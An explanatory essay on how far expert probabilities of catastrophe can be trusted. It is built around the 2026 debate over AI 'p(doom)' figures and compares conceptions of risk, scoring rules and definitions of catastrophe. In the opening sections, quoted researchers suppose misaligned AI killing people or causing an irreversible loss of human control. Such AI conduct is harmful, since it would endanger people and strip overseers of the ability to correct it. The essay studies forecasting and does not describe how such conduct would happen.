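# When expert opinion is a reliable guide to the probability of catastrophe

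## What an expert's probability of catastrophe is

An expert probability is a number between 0 and 1, often written as a percentage, that a person with relevant knowledge gives for how likely an event is. Governments, companies and researchers ask for these numbers when they plan for catastrophes (events above a stated threshold of harm) that have happened rarely or never, such as a reactor meltdown, an engineered pandemic or human extinction through artificial intelligence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but these catastrophes have too few past cases for that, so planners rely on expert judgement instead. That judgement may be good or worthless, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

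### The public figures of autumn 2026

AI researchers use the term "p(doom)" for the chance that AI causes a disaster of the worst kind. The term reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and his own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade (full post in Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported this estimate alongside a figure of 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That same week, the Forecasting Research Institute,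 which collects forecasts on long-run risks, cited much lower numbers from its own panel of AI experts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The panel gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

The highest of these numbers is more than eighty times the lowest. They are answers to different questions, so they should not be read as positions on one scale from calm to alarm.

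Amodei's 25% is the hardest to interpret. He gave it a year earlier, in September 2025, at an event that the news outlet Axios held in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". Because the two add up to 100%, the 25%, taken literally, covers every future that is not a very good one, which would include extinction but also, say, a lasting dictatorship. He probably did not intend anything so exact. He also gave no time period. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless describes the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is much more definite than the remark Axios reported.

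Hubinger did name an outcome and a period, but later reports changed the period. The headline of the Irish Times article *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened the decade to about four years. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but restates it as "by 2030" a few lines later. The change matters because, if the chance were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, and only about 4.4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The share would be even smaller if most of the danger came from later systems, and Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

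In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe differently again, as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. That is more than 800 million people, but it is not extinction. The threshold greatly affects the forecast. The same panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but its median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by then that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A careless writer could call either figure "the risk from AI".

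Other surveys define "catastrophic" as something in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts. It defined catastrophic outcomes to include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other panel's 0.3% by 2030, because a $100 billion loss can happen without any deaths.

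Individual statements often define the catastrophe less precisely than the surveys do. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a single year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, either because they were dead or because a major war had started. The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), about a warning from the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, gave a number and a date but described the event only as a "risk to humanity". In a statement reported by Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers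 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number and spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which people could in principle survive.

An expert's probability also depends on the conditions it assumes, such as how fast AI progresses and what people do about the danger. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and at 5% if it is rapid. Two people could accept both figures and still quote numbers five times apart, because one expects rapid progress and the other does not. In the study that Noetel reports, the number of risks above the 10% line falls from 18 to five when the experts assume that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Most public statements don't include an assumption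 about precautions. Maxwell introduces Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post contains no such condition. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally read estimates of existential risk (extinction, the collapse of civilisation and comparable disasters) as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger, though not always, since economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

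Putting the numbers on a common footing does not make all disagreement go away. A straight line between the panel's 0.3% by 2030 and its 2% by 2050 gives roughly 0.8% by the autumn of 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so a panel that gives 0.8% to the larger class of events cannot consistently give more than that to extinction. Hubinger gives extinction more than 10%. The raw figures, 10% and 2%, were a factor of five apart, and on the same outcome and period the factor is at least twelve. Here there is a real difference in belief, and the original numbers had partly hidden it. (The institute reports medians, so some members of the panel may well agree with Hubinger.)

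### What the number could mean

Philosophers interpret "probability" in several ways, four of which matter here. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar ones. If 12 of every 1,000 pumps of one make fail in their first year, the probability of failure is 1.2%. On a second reading, a probability is a physical tendency of a particular set-up, whether or not anyone repeats it. An atom of carbon-14 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,730 years, and would have it even if no other such atom had ever existed. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability describes a person's confidence. Someone who thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the government falls this year believes to degree 0.2 that it will fall. On the fourth reading, a probability is the support that a body of evidence gives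 to a claim, whatever anyone believes. A player who glimpses that a face-down card from a full pack is red has evidence that supports "it is a heart" to degree one half, even if the player feels sure that it is a diamond.

Beard and colleagues discuss only two readings of probability, frequency and degree of belief. They find that degree of belief dominates research on existential risk, while frequency is more common in public health. They also require anyone who states a degree of belief to give reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update it. A percentage posted on social media without reasons does not meet this requirement.

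The distinction helps with the common complaint that p(doom) is not a statistic. Shendruk objects that nobody has measured or calculated anything, and calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk is right that it is not a frequency, because there is no set of comparable civilisations in which to count the failures. But Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thinks the chance is above 10%, which is a degree of belief. A degree of belief can be faulty because it clashes with the person's other beliefs, as when someone gives extinction a higher chance than the death of a tenth of humanity, or because it is out of line with the evidence. The dispute over whether 10% is reasonable is mostly about what the evidence supports, and pointing out that the number is not a frequency does not settle it.

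Evidence is scarce, though, so a person's estimate depends heavily on their prior, the probability they started with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the ratio of how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose two people start at 1% and 20%. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true moves them to about 2% and 33%, so they still disagree widely. Evidence that is 10,000 times as likely moves both to 99% or more. Most sciences can wait for evidence that strong, but the study of existential risk mostly cannot, as Beard and colleagues point out, so the prior matters far more than it normally would.

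A stated 10% may therefore be firm or soft. Both call for the same odds on a bet placed today, but a month of good research might move a soft 10% to 1% or 40% and leave a firm one unchanged. Axios observes that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, has presented his estimate as soft. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, and Scribner reports him saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess.

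### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

One outcome is not enough to tell whether a forecast of 10% was right, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and their outcomes. Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities were to the outcomes, counting an event that occurred as 1 and one that did not as 0. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. Informativeness is how far the probabilities move away from the overall average to distinguish one case from another.

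Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. Ann says 20% every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ben says 90% on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 2.5% on the other 80, and it rains on two. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are informative. Carl says 100% on 20 days and 0% on the other 80, and it rains on 10 days in each group. His forecasts are the boldest of the three, but he is very badly calibrated.

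A scoring rule turns such a record into a grade. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, (p − o)², averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. For a 10% forecast:

- if the event does not happen, (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01; if it does, (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

Over the 100 days Ben scores 0.0375, Ann 0.16 and Carl 0.20, so Carl's boldness leaves him worse off than Ann's refusal to say anything specific. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and here the best possible score is zero. For the same 10% forecast:

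- if the event does not happen, ln 0.9 = −0.105; if it does, ln 0.1 = −2.303.

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes 10% but reports r expects a Brier score of 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r², which is smallest when r is 0.1. The two rules differ at very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 2%, another gave it 0.002%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −3.9 and −10.8, a heavy penalty for treating the event as practically impossible. This matters for catastrophes because the difference between 2% and 0.002% can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

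None of this does much to show whether Hubinger's forecast or the panel's is better. If humanity survives to the autumn of 2036, a 10% forecast of extinction will get a logarithmic score of −0.105 and a 0.8% forecast a score of −0.008. Someone who began by giving the two forecasts equal weight should then favour the lower one by about 52 to 48. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Harford makes the same point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford sees some promise in asking the same forecasters about smaller losses of life or money, which people can observe and which might tell us something about the larger ones. The panel's 62% forecast of a harmful AI event by 2050 is one example. But a good score on the smaller questions cannot by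 itself establish that a forecaster is also good at the larger one.

### Two meanings of "expert"

When experts have no track record, people judge them by their reputation. Shendruk writes that a well-known AI expert's p(doom) rests on the expert's reputation and not on data, so the public has to trust the source instead of the method. The word "expert" is ambiguous here. It can mean someone whose opinion other people give weight because of a post, a prize or published work, or someone whose probabilities for the kind of event in question are more accurate than other people's.

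Forecasting skill and standing in a subject do not always go together. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers select for their record on short-run questions. They have been accurate on such questions, often without credentials in the subject. A distinguished person can also acquire a say on a topic without claiming any skill in it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety "not because I am an expert", but because he did not know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it. He does believe that mathematical training suits people to contribute, which is a reasonable claim about research but is not a claim about forecasting. A newspaper that presented his p(doom) as the view of a panel member would therefore give it more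 weight than he has claimed for it.

The ambiguity can arise within a single statement. Hubinger also writes in his post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and is not clearly on track to have one. He is about as well placed as anyone to judge that, since it concerns his own field and employer. His 10% depends on it, but also on questions that span more fields than any one person works in: how fast the technology moves, what governments do, whether early accidents bring on a halt, and how hard it is to kill every human being.

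Shendruk goes further and says that studies show expert guesses to be no better than anyone else's. The passage she quotes in support, from a survey of thousands of AI researchers, reports only signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions in the survey. That is a reason not to assume that experts' forecasts are accurate because of their standing. It does not show that AI researchers do as badly as people picked at random, or that they do badly on every kind of question. Even a poor forecaster may be the best one available. Someone given an expert's probability needs to know when the weight people give to an expert's opinion is a sign that the expert's probabilities are likely to be more accurate.

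## Deciding what "risk" means in the case at hand

Calling one expert's probabilities more accurate than another's assumes that there is something for them to match, and people who study risk have never agreed on what that is. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) quotes the engineer Stanley Kaplan on how the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, set up a committee in its early days to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it. The society's *Risk Analysis Foundations* (2015) still offered points for discussion rather than an agreed view.

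"Risk" has several standard technical uses. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by the harm, and a decision in which the probabilities are known. Lung cancer is a risk in the first sense, and smoking is one in the second. Separating these uses still leaves a deeper disagreement, because even people who agree to discuss how likely a catastrophe is can mean different things by "likely". An expert who answers "2%" may therefore be answering a different question from the one asked.

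### A quantity in the world

On the realist conception, risk is a quantity in the world that an estimate can match or miss. The sociologist Eugene Rosa (2010) defends this conception in *The logical status of risk*, where he holds that risk is a state of the world, independent of the people who perceive it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, compare estimating risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. An estimator can give a single figure or a range, such as 240 to 260 marbles with 90% confidence. A narrower range is better if the estimator is well calibrated.

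Comparing risk to the proportion of marbles of one colour in a jar works well for a fleet of similar machines and badly for a single catastrophe. The jar holds a definite number of marbles whether or not anyone counts them. But a catastrophe with a 2% risk of happening by the end of 2050 will either have happened by then or not, so its frequency will be 1 or 0. A realist, who thinks risk exists independently of anyone's beliefs, therefore has to explain which quantity in the world is 2%. It could be a physical tendency, like that of a carbon-14 atom to decay, or the result of a thought experiment. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) imagine taking the same course of action many times and counting how often each outcome follows. The operating record of a reactor design with hundreds of copies partly approximates that experiment. Nobody can run any part of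 the experiment for the arrival of a new technology in the only civilisation available, so an expert can supply the quantity only by understanding the causes well enough to work out what the repetitions would show.

### Probability, loss and the list of scenarios

Hansson describes probability multiplied by harm as the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook, the result is typically in euros per year. A flood with a yearly probability of 1% that would do €10 million of damage is a risk of €100,000 a year, and so is a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 that would do €10 billion of damage. Kaplan and Garrick call the formula misleading because it treats two such floods as equal, when a town may recover from the first and not from the second.

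They propose to keep the parts separate. A risk analysis, on their definition, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer gives one line of a list, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage.

Suppose that a laboratory works with dangerous viruses, and that over its lifetime there is a 5% chance of a small leak that kills 10 people, a 0.5% chance of a regional outbreak that kills 10,000 and a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million. The expected number of deaths is about 5,050, of which 5,000 come from the pandemic. Yet the chance that nobody dies is more than 94%, and none of the scenarios kills close to 5,050 people. It is more informative to add up the probabilities, starting with the deadliest scenario: the chance of 50 million deaths is 0.01%,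 of at least 10,000 deaths 0.51%, and of at least 10 deaths 5.51%. Plotted against the number of deaths, these figures form what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. Because the frequencies themselves are uncertain, they replace the single curve with a family of curves. An analyst can use these to say, for instance, with 90% confidence that the frequency of a given amount of damage is no higher than a stated value.

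Defining risk this way requires more from an expert than a single percentage does, but specialists can each fill in the lines they know about, and other people can check them. No specialist can guarantee that the list is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, worried about scenarios that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a line called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. How much that helps depends on the length of the record, and a five-year-old technology has hardly any. If unlisted accidents happened once in 100 reactor-years on average, the chance of 1,000 reactor-years without one would be about 0.005%. At one in 1,000 reactor-years the chance would be 37%, and at one in 10,000 it would be 90%. A clean record of 1,000 reactor-years therefore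 nearly rules out the first rate but does little to distinguish between the other two.

### What a person believes and how much they know

The probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's list are degrees of belief. To define the scale, they imagine a blindfold draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Before the draw, everyone has the same confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower, and they call that degree of confidence 63.2%. A person who gives a horse a 63.2% chance of winning tomorrow is saying they are as confident that the horse will win as they are that the coupon will be number 632 or lower.

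Risk then depends on who is assessing it. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They argue that talk of an "absolute" risk always turns out to be about somebody else's perception. But they also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, so some opinions are better than others. A good answer is honest and consistent with the person's other beliefs and the evidence. An expert can always supply a degree of belief, but someone who hears it learns only what the expert believes and still has to decide whether to believe it too. Hansson points out that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.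 He gives the example of a person who has carefully checked that a revolver is empty and would confidently say so, but who refuses to let somebody point it at their head and pull the trigger, when a mistake could be fatal.

The Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven includes this worry in his definition of risk, which is the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. A probability is one way of describing that uncertainty, and it always rests on background knowledge that may be limited or mistaken. Aven therefore thinks experts should give the number and also grade the knowledge behind it, based on whether the assumptions are reasonable, how much relevant data there is, whether specialists agree, and how well the processes involved are understood. *A framework for understanding risk* (Ylönen and Aven, 2023) classifies views about risk by two questions, what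 risk is and how it can be known, so a person may believe that risk is real and still doubt that experts can measure it.

Aven's grading of the knowledge behind a probability would show readers how well supported a stated 2% is. Experts are often well placed to supply this grade because they know which assumptions their colleagues dispute. But no scoring rule can grade the statement "my knowledge is weak", and there is no agreed way to weigh a well-supported 1% against a poorly supported 5%. A whole field may also overrate its own understanding.

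### A record of how people decide

For those who lean towards constructivism, a risk assessment is a cultural product that documents a decision. It is good if the people who made it can justify their choices, rather than if its estimate matches the world. Rae and Alexander describe a tradition, which they call phenomenological, in which objective risk may exist as an abstract idea but nobody can separate it from their own experience of it. They take this account from Rosa's *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (1998), although Rosa himself starts from realism and tries to fit the best features of rival views into it. Rae and Alexander add that very few researchers hold either extreme.

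This conception is partly right, because parts of any statement about catastrophe record choices. Someone has to choose whether the threshold is a tenth of humanity or a twentieth, and whether 2050 is the year that matters. Experts can explain what follows from each choice, but they have no special authority to make it. The conception is much less convincing about the rest of the statement. People living below a dam want to know whether it will hold, and that does not depend on whether there is a well-documented agreement that it is safe.

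### Two bombs with the same odds

A different challenge comes from philosophers who think that risk is objective but that probability is the wrong measure of it. Duncan Pritchard made the case in 2015 with a pair of examples, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) examines at length. In each, a scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, where nobody can find it in time. The first bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. The odds of that are about one in 14 million. The second will explode only if three strange things all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of this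 are also one in 14 million.

Pritchard judges the first bomb to be clearly riskier. It would go off if a few coloured balls fell differently, whereas a great deal would have to be different for the second to explode. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and one world is closer than another if less would have to change in the actual world to reach it. Pritchard concludes that the risk of an event depends on how close the closest possible world in which it happens is. On this modal conception of risk, the expert's task is to judge how easily the event could happen, and the answer is good if that judgment is accurate.

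We should check whether other people share this judgement before giving up probability because of this example. Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people in Britain. When asked which bomb they would prefer to be threatened by, 55 chose the second, 17 chose the first and 33 had no preference. But most said the risk was equal, and only about one in three said the first bomb was riskier. Many people apparently prefer the second bomb without thinking it less likely to kill them.

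The preference can also be explained without abandoning probability as the measure of risk. A lottery draw is easier to imagine than the Queen speaking Polish, which takes a story to make plausible. People may feel surer of the lottery odds than of the others. They may also disbelieve the stipulated number, with good reason. A bookmaker gave Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to 1 on a football result similar to the one in the example. Three independent events at about those odds would all happen roughly once in 125 billion trials, which makes the second bomb nearly 9,000 times less likely to explode than the first. Anyone who senses this and calls the second bomb less risky is still judging risk by probability.

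Ebert and colleagues have a more serious objection, about the uses of the modal conception. Suppose you are about to drill into a wall in a Western Australian house built in the 1970s, and you wonder about the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the closest possible world with asbestos in the wall is the actual one, so the risk is as high as it can be. A low risk would therefore imply that there is no asbestos. You would have to settle whether the wall contains asbestos before you could call the risk low, and then you would not need to think about risk.

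Pritchard replies that the actual risk is distinct from a reasonable assessment of it, and that evidence can make it reasonable to judge a risk low even when it is high. O'Sullivan and Mace report a rejoinder from Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, that on the modal conception it is reasonable to judge the risk low only if it is reasonable to judge that the wall contains no asbestos. Someone who has reason to think only that asbestos is fairly unlikely therefore cannot call the risk low, although this is exactly when the word would be useful. The modal conception therefore cannot be a complete guide to decisions.

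The modal conception has a further problem with catastrophes. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* points out that it makes every radical change a low risk, because a radical change is by definition far from the actual world. A world in which AI has killed everyone is very unlike the present one, but nobody who worries about that outcome would accept the dissimilarity as a reason to stop worrying. The history of technology also contains many radical changes that people had good reason to expect.

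### What would call for an explanation

Ebert and colleagues offer another conception, the normic one, which keeps the judgement about the two bombs and avoids the problem with the wall. Here the risk of an event depends on how normal it would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation, however often it happens. When a car fails to start and its owner says "that's not normal", the owner means that there must be an explanation, such as a flat battery. Any particular set of lottery numbers is very infrequent, but it needs no special explanation, because some numbers have to come up. A ten-goal win for the worst team would need one, so the first bomb is the riskier on this conception too. An abnormal event can still happen, so a person can call the risk of asbestos low without first deciding that there is none.

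An expert who knows how a system usually behaves can often make this kind of judgement. The judgement is good if it correctly identifies what would need explaining, given the evidence. O’Sullivan and Mace think people usually reason about risk this way. Their example is a healthy woman deciding whether to run a marathon. Between 0.6 and 1.9 runners in 100,000 die of sudden cardiac arrest during or just after the race. She does not know how to adjust that figure for her sex, age and lack of symptoms, but she can easily see that her death would call for an explanation.

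The main weakness of the normic conception is that risks do not add up. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in 20 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1%. The probability that at least one of them happens is almost 2%. On the normic conception, however, the overall risk is only as great as the risk of the most normal of the 20. On the modal conception, it is only as great as the risk of the closest. Ebert and colleagues see some merit in this, because people do reason from a checklist of low risks to a low overall risk. For example, some regulators ignore every danger below a set level, which makes sense only if many ignored dangers cannot add up to a large one. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, reply that they can. Someone who loses a bet if a die lands on five or six runs a greater risk than someone who loses only on a six. This reply is persuasive for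 catastrophes with many possible causes.

Ebert and colleagues themselves supply another counterexample. A third bomb will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of about one in a billion. It is far less likely to go off than the first bomb, but its explosion would be just as close and just as normal, so the two bombs carry the same risk on either conception. Hirvelä and Paterson add a case from physics. A stick of uncooked spaghetti, bent from both ends, breaks into three or more pieces. This calls for explanation however often a person has seen it, so it counts as a low risk on the normic conception even though it is almost certain. The normic conception would similarly underrate a surprising danger that experts predict from good theory.

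### What a calibrated number can leave out

Closeness and normality remain relevant despite these objections. Imagine two groups of chemical plants, each with one serious accident per 10,000 plant-years. A forecaster who gives every plant a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is perfectly calibrated. An accident in the first group requires several sound barriers to fail together, while an accident in the second requires one operator to look away during a rare and brief fault. The probability is the same for both groups, as it is for Pritchard's bombs, but on the modal conception the second group carries more risk because much less would have to be different for an accident to happen.

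Engineers at the second group of plants may have direct evidence from near misses of how little stood between their plant and an accident. Their incident log might include a night when pressure rose past the limit and a technician noticed only because she had come back for her coat. The log may also contain evidence of how normal an accident would be. If operators silence an alarm every week, an accident that began with a silenced alarm would need little explanation. Someone who asks these engineers only for a probability will not learn any of this.

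A near miss is also evidence about probability, and a forecaster who learns of one should usually raise the estimate. This limits what the example proves. If the near misses are news to the forecaster, they show that the estimate was out of date. Probability and closeness differ only when the forecaster has already taken the near misses into account. Even then, the log shows which barrier to repair, which the estimate does not. Near misses are also imperfect evidence of closeness, because a barrier that wasn't needed that night might have held if it had been. And some catastrophes would arrive without smaller failures beforehand, so a log with no near misses does not show that catastrophe is far away.

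### One conception or several

Ebert and colleagues suggest keeping both the probability and normality conceptions of risk, since probability separates the first bomb from the third and normality separates the first from the second. On their pluralist view, the ordinary idea of risk can be made precise in two legitimate ways, each with its own standard of good judgement. They leave out the modal conception, but O'Sullivan and Mace accept it for some purposes, such as the theory of knowledge. O'Sullivan and Mace argue that the conceptions vary because people need the concept of risk to reduce harm when they are uncertain, and different situations call for different forms of it.

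Hirvelä and Paterson object that a pluralist must explain which form of risk to use in a given case and how to calculate with a mixture of forms. O'Sullivan and Mace answer the first demand, but their marathon example supports their answer better for everyday choices than for expert advice, because a panel may have months to work and access to medical statistics that the runner lacks.

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* gives a stronger argument against using closeness or normality to set priorities. Suppose two bombs are equally likely to explode, but the lottery bomb would kill 1,000 people and the horse-race bomb would kill slightly more. If closeness matters in addition to probability, it must outweigh some small difference in deaths. A bomb squad that gave closeness this weight would go to the lottery bomb, and over many such choices it would let more people die. The argument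 is persuasive when the probabilities are known to be equal. They rarely are outside thought experiments, and when they aren't, closeness and normality are useful as evidence about the probability and as guides to prevention.

Hirvelä and Paterson try to combine the conceptions in one measure. Each possible world gets a weight according to its similarity to the actual world, and the risk of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. In their example, five worlds have similarities of 1 (the actual world), 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 3, gives weights that add up to 1. An event that happens in the two worlds at 0.7 has a risk of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, while one that happens in the worlds at 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2. Each event happens in two of the five worlds, but the first is riskier because its worlds are more similar to the actual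 world. The measure lets risks add up and gives the expected ranking of all three bombs as long as none of them goes off.

But if the horse, the football team and the Queen all do what the second bomb requires, the ranking of the first two reverses, because the explosion is then part of the actual world. Hirvelä and Paterson accept this. The correct weights therefore depend partly on what will happen, which is what a forecaster doesn't know. There is also no agreed way to measure how similar worlds are. Finally, the theory gives less weight to futures that differ greatly from the present, so it shares some of the modal conception's trouble with radical change.

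The table applies each conception to the same sentence, "a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050".

| Conception | What the sentence means | What would make it good | Can expert opinion supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | The world has a 2% tendency towards catastrophe by 2050 | Closeness to the true figure | Only with comparable cases or a sound grasp of the causes |
| Probability times loss | Half of a risk estimate; the size of the loss is missing | The right probability and the right average loss | Partly, since the loss may span many fields |
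| Triplet (Kaplan and Garrick) | The total for a list of scenarios that the sentence leaves out | A complete list with sound entries | Yes for entries in the expert's field, but not for completeness |
| Degree of belief | The expert thinks odds of 49 to 1 against are fair | Honesty, consistency and fit with the evidence | Always, though the belief may be worth little |
| Uncertainty and knowledge (Aven) | 2%, on background knowledge of unstated strength | A number that fits the knowledge, and a fair grading of that knowledge | Often, and the grading may be more useful than the number |
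| Constructivist | A record of how seriously some group has chosen to take the danger | Choices that the group can justify | Yes, as one voice among several |
| Modal | Nothing definite; 2% does not fix how much would have to change | A correct judgement of how easily it could happen | Partly, from near misses and knowledge of safeguards |
| Normic | Nothing definite; 2% does not fix how abnormal it would be | A correct judgement of what would need explaining | Yes for familiar systems, poorly for new ones |
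| Unified (Hirvelä and Paterson) | Futures with a catastrophe carry 2% of the total weight | The right futures with the right weights | Not yet, for lack of a measure of similarity |

### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" still needs a definition in every row of the table. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson starts by comparing deaths from two causes in Austria. A train disaster at Kaprun killed 155 people, the country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in a single year, but few people would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares three definitions that might explain the difference, and experts would be answering a different question under each one.

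The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a certain threshold. Whether that happens depends on what counts as one outcome. If 155 people die in separate road accidents, perhaps nobody would call it a catastrophe, but if they die because a government raised the speed limit, the deaths can be counted together as the outcome of that decision. The same problem would arise if faulty software in many unconnected products killed a million people. An expert who counts each failure separately could give a very low probability of catastrophe, and one who adds them up could give a high one, even if they agree about what will happen.

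Ralph Keeney's definition compares risks rather than outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with a smaller chance of a larger death toll is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is thus more catastrophic than one certain death. To apply this definition, an expert has to give probabilities for events of different sizes, much as in a risk curve, rather than a single probability of "catastrophe". Stefánsson objects that the definition needs precise probabilities, which nobody has for artificial intelligence or deliberate changes to the climate, though people commonly regard both as catastrophic risks.

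Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before, so speed matters as well as size. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also depends on speed, because it requires more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. A decline that killed the same number over 30 years would not count, so an expert who mainly feared slow decline could truthfully give a low probability.

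Even a well-defined question about risk can be unanswerable if it asks for a probability that experts don't know. Stefánsson distinguishes three cases: people know the probability of a catastrophe, they know only that it is more or less likely than something else, or they know only that it is possible. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact with good confidence, but a biologist might be able to say only that one kind of accident is more likely than another. If a form requires a percentage, the biologist will write one, and the reader will assume it is as well founded as the astronomers' figure.

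### Judging an estimate by its use

Rae and Alexander judge a claim by the conception of risk that the people making it rely on. This rule prevents evaluators from picking whichever standard a given number happens to pass. An assessment that serves only to explain how a decision came about should be judged by how well it justifies the choices in it, not by its accuracy. But an estimate used to decide what to do about a risk has to describe that risk well. They observe that most practical risk assessment is broadly realist.

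An estimate that influences a decision must still pass the accuracy test, even if it is called an aid to discussion. Suppose that a ministry circulates the 2% figure "for discussion only" and then spends a billion dollars on prevention. One can test that label by asking what the ministry would have spent if the figure had been 0.02% or 20%. If the amount would have been different, the ministry was relying on the figure to be roughly right.

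Sometimes a probability estimate is useful even if it isn't accurate. Two advisers might write down 1% and 30%, compare notes, and discover that one of them was counting civil war as a catastrophe. Even if they then throw both numbers away, the comparison has shown them that they were using different definitions. A company might also write up its reasons for a decision it has already taken, and that document should be judged by whether it gives the real reasons. But the company cannot later use the same document as evidence that its plant is safe, because that would be a claim about the plant.

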